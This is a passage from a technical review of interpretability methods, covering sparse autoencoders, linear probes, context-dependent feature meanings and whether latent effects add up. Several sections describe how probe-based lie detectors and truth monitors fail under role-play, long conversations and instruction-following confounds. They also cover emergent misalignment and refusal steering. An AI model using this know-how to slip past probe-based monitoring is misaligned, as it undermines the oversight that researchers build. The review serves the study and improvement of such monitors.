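The word directions were no better than random ones, even with nonlinear probes. The probe on the whole activation had high accuracy, but this fell to 0.28, below chance, when Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on some pairs of people and tested it on another pair. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the models have a general direction for "the one who did it".

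The word directions can still matter for binding even if the probe can't read binding from them. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, removing the ten most active word directions at the person's name reduced the model's accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%. Removing random directions had almost no effect specific to binding. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to binding.

The method has only one direction per word, so it has no separate entry for "doctor as the one who acts". An SAE could learn one, so its latents might show who did what even where the list of words doesn't.

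## How the meaning of a direction shifts with context

A binding mark such as "second pair" means the same thing in every text, even though the pair itself differs. Labels for latents need similar stability. A label that a researcher gives a direction after studying it in some texts is useful only if it also holds in others.

Context can cause two different problems. The model may use different latents in different contexts, as with the separate latents for "the" in abstract algebra and in physics. This makes the dictionary longer, but each label stays correct. Alternatively, the same direction may represent something else in a new context. Its label is then wrong, and you couldn't tell from the list of active latents.

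### A direction for "factual" that reversed

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026) found what looks like the second problem in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. Then they trained a linear probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. The probe's weights define a "factuality" direction.

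To follow this direction through a conversation, they asked held-out questions at different points and calculated a margin, which adds up

(probe's score for the factual answer) − (probe's score for the non-factual answer)

over all the questions. A positive margin means that the direction still separates the answers correctly. If the direction had merely stopped working, the margin would be near zero. A negative margin means that it separates them the wrong way round.

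The margin turned negative after a simple prompt that told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of wrong answers. In the probe's training data, the factual answer was always the one the model was supposed to give, so the probe could have learned either property. The negative margin therefore doesn't mean that the model's representation of the facts about sound in a vacuum had changed. To separate the two properties, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on data that also included opposite-day examples, in which the factual answer is the one the model is not supposed to give.

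The retrained direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither of them, and the researchers replayed the text as if it had. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but roughly unchanged for general questions. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

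| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious. So the effect seems to depend on whether the model has apparently taken a position itself, and not just on what the text is about. Adding an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers partly undid the reversal.

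The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed weaker reversals and the 4-billion version almost none. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but its answers about consciousness were no better than guessing even without a conversation, so there was nothing to reverse. The study shows that such reversals happen, but it used too few conversations to measure how common they are.

### Did the direction change, or the judgement?

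There are at least three possible explanations. The direction's meaning may have changed, or it may have stayed the same while the model's judgement about chakras changed. It is also possible that the probe always measured something that usually accompanies factuality, rather than factuality itself.

The general questions are evidence that the direction's meaning did not change. The researchers asked them at the same points in the conversation and used the same probe, so if the direction had come to mean "false", the margin on these questions would have reversed too.

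A steering vector tested on short prompts can backfire in a long conversation, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the direction's meaning has changed. Lampinen and colleagues steered with a related direction, read just before the answer, that predicts whether the factual answer is "yes". Without a conversation, adding this direction made the model say "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, adding it made the model say "no" more often to questions about chakras. For consciousness, the effect was about the same before and after the conversation. By then, the model was answering every chakra question incorrectly. Later layers may have been turning "the factual answer is yes" into "no", as they have to on opposite day, in which case the direction would still mean the same as before.

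*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes another hypothesis, that models represent truth along a range of directions, some general and some specific to one domain. A probe trained on science questions might then miss the directions that matter for claims about chakras. That would explain a margin near zero, but not a clearly negative one.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and its representations follow that role. The opposite-day control can't rule this out. On opposite day, the speaker says false things but still knows what is true, while the speaker in the chakra conversation seems to believe what it says. A direction that represents what the current speaker considers true would therefore pass the control and still reverse in the chakra conversation. Behaviour doesn't show whether the model is playing a role either. *Accumulating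 Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model states or does after context has built up, and a model playing a role would also meet that definition.

### Probes that learned something else

The third explanation has strong support from work on lie detectors, probes meant to reveal when a model says something it represents as false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

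Most of the probes did well when the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the character. But they could have done so just by detecting which system prompt the model had received, so the researchers also put both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, they made the true answer break an instruction. For example, if the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the options are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is incorrect but follows the instruction.

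The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the probe always ranks true answers above false ones, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always ranks them the wrong way round.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
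| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' own mix | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Seven of the eight published probes scored below 0.4 on the last test, so they apparently relied heavily on whether an answer followed instructions. The eighth passed that test but failed others. The researchers trained their own probe on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt called for the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the last test is unsurprising, because its training data separated truth from following instructions in much the same way. Its result for characters is more informative, because its training data included none.

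The new probe also scored at least 0.90 on Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Lampinen and colleagues saw the reversals. So that model has a direction that keeps tracking the assistant's view while the model plays a character. The two training methods are similar, since the opposite-day examples also require wrong answers. The results may differ because von Klinski and colleagues used a one-line prompt and a single reply rather than a long conversation. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would help test this explanation. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that more confounders remain to be found. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all their confounder tests almost perfectly but still scored 0.17 with the character's prompt.

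### Playing a character and being trained into one

If playing a role changed the model's own judgement, the effect should also show up outside the answers the model gives in that role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared false statements that a historical figure would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. For Darwin, the first kind includes the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether". The paper scaled the probe's scores so that 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

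Prompting a model to play such a figure, or fine-tuning it on 300 answers in character, changed what it said but had little effect on these scores. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B raised the score of the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. More thorough training, on a written description of the character and on its introspection, raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time.

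The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The scores of false statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them rose by 0.28. The direction that best separated true from false statements also changed, and the new direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original. This is better evidence that the direction itself changed than anything in the conversation study, but producing the change required altering the model's weights.

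The small effect of prompting is hard to reconcile with the large reversals in Gemma. One possible reason is that Gemma's answers about consciousness and chakras were less reliable to begin with. Sturgeon and colleagues also used other models and did not use long conversations. The reversals probably reflect what is true for the role rather than a lasting change in what the model knows, but a monitor that relies on the probe would fail in either case.

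Some sensitivity to context is necessary. One task in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) pairs a premise, which describes a picture of four children playing in water, with the conclusion that the children are wet, which can't be judged without the premise. The probes' scores responded to such premises, but also to irrelevant or scrambled ones. Moving the premise's activation along the truth direction also changed the conclusion's position along that direction, which suggests that the model uses it to draw the inference.

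### What SAEs assume about earlier tokens

An SAE processes each token's activation on its own. *Priors in Time* works out what this assumes by reading the SAE's loss as a statement about probabilities. The squared error then measures how poorly the latents account for the activation, and the sparsity penalty measures how unlikely those latents were in the first place. The penalties for the tokens of a text add up, which corresponds to multiplying their probabilities:

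P(z₁, z₂, …) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × …

where z₁ is the list of latent strengths at the first token and R is the penalty. According to this formula, knowing the latents at one token says nothing about those at the next. Every factor also has the same form, so the expected number of active latents is the same at the beginning of a text as at the end.

Real activations fit neither assumption. In the two language models that *Priors in Time* examined, a combination of the preceding 500 activations explained up to 80% of the variance in the current one. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at a given position also rose steadily through the text, as expected if information builds up.

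If an activation varies in more dimensions than the SAE has latents available to represent it, the SAE has to approximate it piece by piece. The paper proves that the SAE must then represent some very similar activations with different sets of latents. A reader would see latents switch on and off from word to word even though little had changed in the model.

These assumptions are weaker than they sound, however. The loss allows a latent to fire on many tokens in a row. If every activation in a French text contains the "French" direction, the SAE will do best by using the "French" latent each time. Each activation also includes information that attention has brought in from earlier tokens. And only some SAEs fix the number of active latents per token, while an L1 penalty discourages extra latents but allows them. But when several sets of latents explain an activation about equally well, nothing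 in an ordinary SAE's loss favors the latents that were active on recent tokens.

### Separating the predictable from the new

*Priors in Time* proposes an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation in two:

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

Here D is the dictionary. The predictable part pₜ is a weighted average of codes from earlier tokens, with weights computed by a small attention layer. An ordinary SAE then encodes the remainder as the novel part nₜ, which is the only part that has to be sparse.

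On Gemma 2 2B, this explained 79% of the variance in activations on web text, the same as the best ordinary SAE in the comparison. The predictable part contributed about 80% of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 66%. The predictable part therefore seems to represent a large component that changes slowly, while the novel part seems to represent most of what changes from token to token.

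In 50 generated stories with clear scene changes, the predictable codes were similar within a scene and different between scenes. Ordinary SAE codes had low similarity both within and between scenes. In chats, the predictable codes also separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly over the conversation. Part of this follows from the design, because averages over nearly the same earlier tokens differ little from one token to the next, so the match with scene boundaries is more informative than the smoothness.

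Two other tests depend less on smoothness. The first uses the sentence "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb but most readers first take it for a noun. The predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE codes followed the misleading one. In the second test, the researchers placed ordinary words on an invented map and gave the model a long random walk across it. The model gradually learned which words were neighbours. The predictable codes reproduced the shape of the map, and replacing the last word's code with another word's changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words. None of the other codes allowed such an edit. This limited result is the only causal evidence for the method.

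The predictable part isn't sparse, so researchers can't read it as a short list of latents. The split also worked less well in a deep layer of Llama, where the novel part tended to dominate.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the list of latents but changes the training. It reserves 20% of them for slow-moving content and adds a loss that trains these latents to be more similar between neighbouring tokens than between different texts. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs explained 75% of the variance, about as much as ordinary ones, and probes predicted a text's topic from them more accurately. Steering with the slow latents also changed the subject of the model's output with less damage to its coherence.

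Bhalla and colleagues found a trade-off between topic and grammar. When they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy at identifying a token's source text rose by 11 percentage points, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. When they joined unrelated texts, some latents that fired in one text kept firing in the next. This may be because the model retains old context, but the loss also encourages latents to persist.

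*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions how smooth such content is, because latents for concepts in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a latent's direction continues after the latent stops firing, and that earlier latent strengths help reconstruct later activations. Both could be true if a lasting signal only sometimes crosses the latent's threshold. A list of active latents would then omit a concept that is still present.

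### Words with several senses

Ambiguous words are a simple test of whether context changes which latents fire. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth". In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. They checked whether the strongest latent for the word in GPT-2 Small was the same when the meaning was the same, and different when it wasn't.

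Larger dictionaries did better, up to about 49,000 latents. SAEs with the plain ReLU did better overall than newer types that reconstruct activations more accurately for the same sparsity, so improving that trade-off doesn't necessarily help separate meanings. From about the sixth layer on, words with different meanings more often had different strongest latents. The researchers take this as a sign that the model works out the meaning gradually. But an SAE that fires at random scores nearly perfectly on this measure, because its strongest latent almost always differs. The same problem affects their finding that attention outputs separate meanings best, since those outputs also did worse at using the same latent for the same meaning.

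The strongest latent may also be unrelated to the word's meaning. For "space" as in astronauts, it promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", which fit that meaning. For "ball" as in a formal dance, its top two tokens were "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics", so that latent seems to concern spelling. A fairer test would compare all the active latents, as the researchers suggest.

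### Labels that depend on the dataset

Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, or by having a language model read them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), showed that this can be misleading for neurons. The paper describes neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. On questions from the website Quora, the neuron fired most strongly on those about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, it fired most strongly on sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In novels, the top passages were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set of examples looks like good evidence for a different, unrelated label.

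Neuron 221 wasn't unusual, since the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They also looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction, or a random sample. Both annotators saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons, 27 of 33 from random directions and 4 of 29 from random samples. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the model, because random directions produce such sets about as often as neurons do.

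According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, a direction can seem to mean different things in different datasets partly because of how the activations are arranged. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between datasets. Annotators who see patterns too readily make the problem worse.

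Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. The researchers divided sentences into five groups by how strongly a neuron activated, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce in four datasets at once.

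SAE latents should do better than single neurons, because SAE training favors directions that are active on few inputs. But a label based on top examples has the same weakness, since it describes only the strongest activations on one collection of text. A more reliable procedure would take examples from several kinds of text, since examples from Wikipedia would have shown that the label "questions about songs" did not hold in general. It would also cover the whole range of activation strengths and give labelers some random directions as a control.

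Even a varied collection of short texts would miss a direction whose meaning reverses late in a conversation. People who want to monitor a model with a direction also need to test it late in long conversations and in role-play, using examples that separate the intended property from others the direction might track instead. For a truth direction, such examples include true answers that break an instruction and false answers that fit the character the model is playing.

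## Whether single-feature effects add up and new combinations can be predicted

A list of reliably labelled latents would still not show what happens when several of them change at once. A researcher who knows how a model behaves with "Texas" removed and with "capital" removed can use those two results to predict its behaviour with both removed only if the effects add up. Dictionaries and probes face a similar problem, because they may be applied to texts that combine features which never occurred together in their training texts.

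### The share that no sum explains

Measuring the interaction of two features takes four runs. Sixteen latents form 120 pairs and 65,536 subsets, so Ma and colleagues summarise all their interactions in one number, the SAE Additivity Residual. They delete each of the 16 strongest latents on a prompt with 50% probability, at one layer and one token position, and record the behaviour g for 384 random subsets. They fit an additive formula to 256 of these subsets, which predicts g as a constant plus a fixed amount for each remaining latent. The residual is the share of the variance in g across the other 128 subsets that the formula does not explain.

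The earlier example with two features, where g was 0, 1, 1 and 5, shows how this works:

| Features present | g | Best additive formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| First only | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| Second only | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| Both | 5 | 4.25 | 0.75 |

The best formula is −0.75 plus 2.5 for each feature. Its squared errors total 2.25, while the squared distances of the four responses from their mean total 14.75. The residual is therefore 2.25/14.75 = 9/59, or about 15%.

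The interaction gives the same answer. Ma and colleagues prove that each pair of latents adds the square of its average interaction, divided by 16, to the unexplained variance. The interaction here is 3, so the pair adds 9/16, out of a total variance of 59/16. Interactions among three or more latents add further terms.

Even when the residual is small, the usual practice of testing one latent at a time in one context can give bad predictions. Someone who switches on each feature alone sees an effect of 1 and predicts that g will be 2 with both on, but it is actually 5. Someone who starts with both on and removes each one alone sees an effect of 4 and predicts that g will be −3 with neither on, but it is actually 0. The additive formula predicts much better than either method because it is fitted to all four responses.

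### Removing latents that are already active

Ma and colleagues measured the residual in 57 settings across seven models, several layers and six behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject or recalling a fact. The median over prompts was above zero in every setting. Any nonlinearity in the later layers would produce a positive residual, so its size is more informative. At the main layer they studied in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the residual ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, so a sum of single effects explained more than 90% of the variance in each.

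Those layers are fairly late, and residuals were usually larger in earlier layers. For copying a name in GPT-2 Small, the residual fell from 30% at layer 4 to 1.3% at layer 10. An early latent's effect passes through more nonlinear steps, and random mixtures of latents showed mostly the same trend, so part of the decline is not caused by the SAE. Llama was an exception. Its residual for the same task fell from 20% at layer 8 to 4% at layer 21, then rose to 26% at layer 27.

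To test whether the SAE's latents matter, the researchers compared them with rotations. A rotation replaces the 16 contributions with 16 new vectors that span the same space and have the same sum, but each new vector mixes all the latents. The SAE's latents had a lower median residual in all 18 comparisons. In Mistral 7B, the gap was large for verb agreement (0.0218 against 0.1196) but almost zero for comparing numbers (0.0646 against 0.0656).

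This is good evidence that later layers treat the latents more separately than they treat arbitrary mixtures of them. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, and they produce more unusual activations. By a rough calculation, a rotated subset leaves any given latent with a negative strength, or with more than its original strength, about a third of the time. That never happens when latents are only kept or removed, and it may explain some of the gap.

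A low residual also doesn't show that the latents are atomic. If "blue" and "square" interact strongly but the SAE has a single latent for "blue square", the test removes both features at once and can't detect their interaction. A dictionary with composed latents could therefore look more additive than one that separates the features.

Adding a term for each pair improved the predictions further. Ma and colleagues measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of subsets that the fit had not used. Average rank fidelity rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959, with an increase in all 18 combinations. The subset with the highest predicted response fell short of the best subset by 2.7% of the range with the additive formula and by 0.5% with the pair terms.

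Much of what single effects miss seems to lie in pairs. The pair formula's advantage doesn't come only from having 137 coefficients instead of 17, because when the researchers replaced its 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms, the predictions were worse in every combination. But the extra coefficients take more data to fit. With only 160 subsets for fitting, the pair formula ordered the remaining subsets better than the single-effect formula in just 9 of the 18 combinations.

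Effects were no more predictable when reconstruction was better. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B, a prompt's reconstruction error had almost no correlation (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often the additive formula got the direction of a change wrong. The additivity residual correlated with how often this happened at 0.27 to 0.43.

### What sixteen latents leave out

The residual grows with the number of latents in the test. In Gemma 3 1B, going from 6 latents to 20 raised it from 4.6% to 8.7% for comparing numbers and from 2.1% to 3.2% for copying names. The growth is slow, perhaps because the later latents are weaker. But the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues compared had about 40 active latents per token, which form 780 pairs. An explanation that involves removing most of them at once could be well outside the range Ma and colleagues tested.

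How well single-feature effects add up also depends on how much of each contribution the intervention removes. If the response is smooth, removing half of each contribution instead of all of it roughly halves the single effects and reduces the interactions between pairs to about a quarter. The residual compares squared quantities, so it should also fall to about a quarter. In the experiment, removing half lowered the residual in eight of nine settings.

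The combined effect of larger removals can differ noticeably from the sum of their separate effects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split the contributions of 455 latents in GPT-2 into a part along the activations' main direction of variation and a part perpendicular to it. Removing the first part raised the prediction loss by 0.83, and removing the second raised it by 1.32. Removing both raised it by 2.39, which is 11% more than the sum of the two.

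The most serious omission is probably interactions between features at different token positions. Ma and colleagues intervene at one token, so they can't detect effects that depend on whether features at two tokens match. Feng and Steinhardt found the strong interaction between binding IDs only because they changed the names and the countries separately, and they would have missed it if they had kept either one fixed throughout.

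Redundancy between tokens has the opposite sign and is just as easy to miss. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the latents behind a chatbot's personas, points out that a model may read the same information at several tokens, so if a researcher removes it at one token, the model can recover it at another. Each copy then seems unimportant when removed alone, although removing all of them would change the behaviour.

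### Combined steering

Steering usually adds something that was not already present. Most of the research has tested one latent at a time, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) described predicting how several combine or interfere as an open challenge. Ma and colleagues tested combinations of 16 latents in Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer. They added the directions of 1,024 random subsets and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They used half of the subsets to fit the formulas and the other half to test them.

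| Measure | Removing latents | Combined steering |
|---|---|---|
| Residual of the additive formula | 0.015–0.082 | 0.642 |
| Rank fidelity, additive formula | 0.9782 | 0.5874 |
| Rank fidelity with pairs | 0.9959 | 0.7790 |

Single-feature effects explained only about a third of the variance in steering. Adding terms for pairs of features helped a lot but still left 39% unexplained. The effect of adding pairs varied by subject, raising rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowering it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the figures for individual subjects are noisy.

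It would be wrong to conclude that removal is additive and steering isn't, because the two experiments differ in at least four ways.

The first difference is the scale of g. Most of the removal tests recorded the difference between the scores of two tokens, which responds to every small change, whereas accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. Rates such as accuracy often follow an S-shaped curve, as *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports for refusals when a vector that makes a model refuse requests is strengthened. On such a curve, the interaction between the same two pushes can be positive or negative, depending on where the model starts. Suppose each push adds 2 to the log odds of a refusal, so the interaction in log odds is zero. If the model starts at 2%, one push takes it to 12% and both take it to 50%, which is an interaction of +28 percentage points. If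 it starts at 50%, one push takes it to 88% and both take it to 98%, which is an interaction of −28 points.

The removals and the steering also differed in depth, with all the removals at one late layer and the steering at 16 layers between 12 and 30. A direction added at layer 12 changes what every later layer computes, including the activation that the next direction is added to.

Steering also takes the model further from its normal activations than removing a latent does. Removal leaves an activation made of parts the model produced itself, while adding several foreign directions may not. When Wurgaft and colleagues searched for interventions that would make the output change naturally, the activations mostly followed the curve they had fitted to the model's own activations, not a straight line.

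Finally, the 16 steering latents have no obvious connection to the exam. They come from *CorrSteer* (2025), which picks latents whose strength correlates with correct answers. One fires on timestamps and another on advice about time management. The residual is a share of the total variance, so if the latents' separate effects on accuracy are small and erratic, it will be high even if their interactions are small too. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the best and worst subsets differ in accuracy by ten percentage points or by half of one.

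The number of latents mattered more in steering than in the removals. The residual was 0.26 with 6 steering latents and about 0.8 with 16 to 20, in a smaller sample of subsets. The larger sample gave 0.64 for 16 latents, so these estimates are not precise. Steering at a single late layer, with the score of the correct answer as g, would show which of the differences matters most.

Combined steering can fail even when the features don't interact. *ORBIT* (2026) compared steering vectors for different tones and found a cosine similarity of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". Adding "expert" to "concise" at equal strength therefore cancels almost half of the push towards concise answers. The effects could still add up perfectly, since the "expert" vector would also make answers less concise on its own. A researcher who had measured only its effect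 on expertise would not predict this loss of concision.

### Swapping a country and a relation

Steering latents together can work much better when they have clear roles. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that represent a country, such as China, and latents that represent a relation, such as "capital of", and then replaced both at once (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*).

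They ran prompts about countries through Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE at every layer, and kept the latents that were among the five strongest at any token. They linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 over the prompt, and dropped those that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. This left separate groups of linked latents. Usually two or three groups affected the answer far more than the others, including one for the country and one for the relation.

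On a prompt asking for the capital of China, removing the China group made the model name other capitals, with Madrid the most likely. Removing the "capital" group raised the probability of "China" and "Shanghai". When the researchers removed both groups and amplified the groups for Nigeria and "language", the model answered "English".

They did the same for translating words and for changing verbs, for example into the past tense. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that fits the new combination.

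| Task | New country or word only | New relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two swaps failed independently, both should succeed in about 89% of cases for country facts (0.96 × 0.93) and in 74% for translation. The observed rate matches this prediction for country facts but is 10 points lower for translation, so the two swaps interfere a little with each other in translation.

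The averages for verbs combine very different results. Asking for the first letter of a new verb worked 79% of the time, but asking for the past tense, a synonym or an antonym almost never worked. Some failures suggest that a group had the wrong label. When the group labeled "sink" was amplified and the past tense was requested, the model produced "sought" and "slid", so that group may represent words that start with S.

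When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential latent for each country and relation, swapping both succeeded in 75% of the country questions. Using groups of latents raised this to 90%, which fits the earlier finding that SAEs divide one feature among several latents. The latents' descriptions would not have been enough to find these groups, because none of the groups for Spain contained a latent with "Spain" in its description.

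These success rates are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers chose the groups for country facts partly because removing them had the expected effect, and they also tuned the steering strength. The combinations aren't strictly new either, since the researchers had used prompts about Nigeria's language to identify both the Nigeria group and the language group.

The result doesn't require an interaction either. "English" would score highest if the Nigeria group raised the scores of everything Nigerian and the language group raised the scores of all languages, much as the separate scores for "sport" and "Michael Jordan" add up to basketball. Koromilas and colleagues' steering test, in which adding two directions was enough to produce "Keystone XL", also suggests that no interaction is needed. Measuring an interaction would require swapping each group separately and both together, then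 comparing the score of "English" in each case.

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a small model in which an entity and a relation combine almost exactly by addition. The first layer gives each fact an address, and the sum of one vector for the entity and one for the relation explains 99.8% of the variance in these addresses. The next layer finds a fact by matching its address, and changing the address made the model retrieve a different fact. SAEs trained on the same activations didn't have clean latents for the address, even though the model lost no accuracy when it ran on their reconstructions.

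### Why additive activations make new combinations predictable

If colours and shapes add up in the activations, one can work out a combination without ever having seen it:

blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

This rearranges the sum that distinguished Thorpe's two codes earlier, so it holds in the separate code but not in the pair code.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if two concepts with n values each combine additively, a linear classifier needs training examples of only two combinations per value to classify all the others correctly. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 combinations out of 10,000. The paper also notes that being able to read a feature from the activations isn't enough for this generalization, as the pair code illustrates.

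Real vision models represent combinations of concepts approximately as sums of one vector per concept. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trained linear probes on 10% of all combinations of concepts such as shape, size and colour, then tested them on unseen combinations. The probes were more accurate on models whose activations fit such a sum more closely. This is a correlation across models, so a third factor, such as better overall training, could explain both the closer fit and the higher accuracy.

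In language models, Dawlah and colleagues' probe for who did what failed a similar test on a new pair of people.

### Dictionaries on combinations they have not seen

Under superposition, a linear probe may fail to read the features even when activations are additive. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested this in simulations with new combinations of features, mostly with ten active at a time. The first feature occurred only with features from one half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the other half in the test data. The task was to tell whether the first feature was strong.

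This split exposes shortcuts. If "blue" occurs only with "square" or "circle" during training, a probe for "blue" can put some weight on the shapes without losing training accuracy. That weight is useless or misleading when the probe is tested on a blue star.

A search that used the true directions got about 97% of the new combinations right, even with 10,000 features, so the necessary information was in the activations. The other methods were not given the true directions. With up to 500 features, classical dictionary learning reached 92% on new combinations and a linear probe reached 83%. Classical dictionary learning alternates between searching for the best few entries for each activation separately and adjusting the directions. SAE codes were no more useful for the task than the raw activations.

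An SAE could fail here because the directions in its dictionary are wrong, or because its encoder computes the latents in one quick step that it learned from the training combinations and that may not suit new ones. To separate the two causes, the researchers kept each SAE's directions and replaced its encoder with the slower search. The learned directions were the main problem, since the replacement hardly helped most types of SAE. Their agreement with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whereas classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes.

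The encoders were also poor. With 5,000 features, 10 of them active, the ReLU encoder activated about 120 latents, and only about one in a hundred of these was correct. One kind of SAE, which caps the number of active latents, did better with 100 features. Its directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and it scored 0.87 on new combinations. This advantage disappeared with 5,000 features.

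Classical dictionary learning also failed at that size, which the paper presents as a sign that learning a large dictionary is the central difficulty. Too little training data is a simpler explanation for at least part of the failure. The experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training examples, so with 5,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appeared in only about ten examples. With 100 features, most SAEs barely improved when the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 examples, and one type got worse. Whether more data would help with thousands of features remains an open question.

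The SAEs also recovered the true features poorly on familiar combinations, so new combinations made an existing problem worse. The failure on new combinations has so far been shown only on artificial activations. The paper's tests on real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, contained no new combinations, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary text. On Gemma, classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% on eight classification tasks, a probe on the raw activations 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. This is the order the artificial data would suggest, but the differences are small.

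### A dictionary that is told the concepts

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues avoided both difficulties by giving the dictionary labels for the concepts present. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition* (2026), they wrote roughly 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a fixed set of concepts such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "holding a coffee". Each concept has its own block of ten latents, which are zero unless the prompt contains the concept. Training adjusts the values in each block and the decoder's directions to reproduce the vectors that the generator's text encoder outputs for the prompts.

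El Harzli and colleagues left some combinations out of these prompts, such as blond hair with blue eyes in certain scenes. To create a missing combination, they took the code for a dark-haired, blue-eyed person, set the dark-hair block to zero and filled in the blond-hair block. They then decoded the result and gave it to the image generator. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image.

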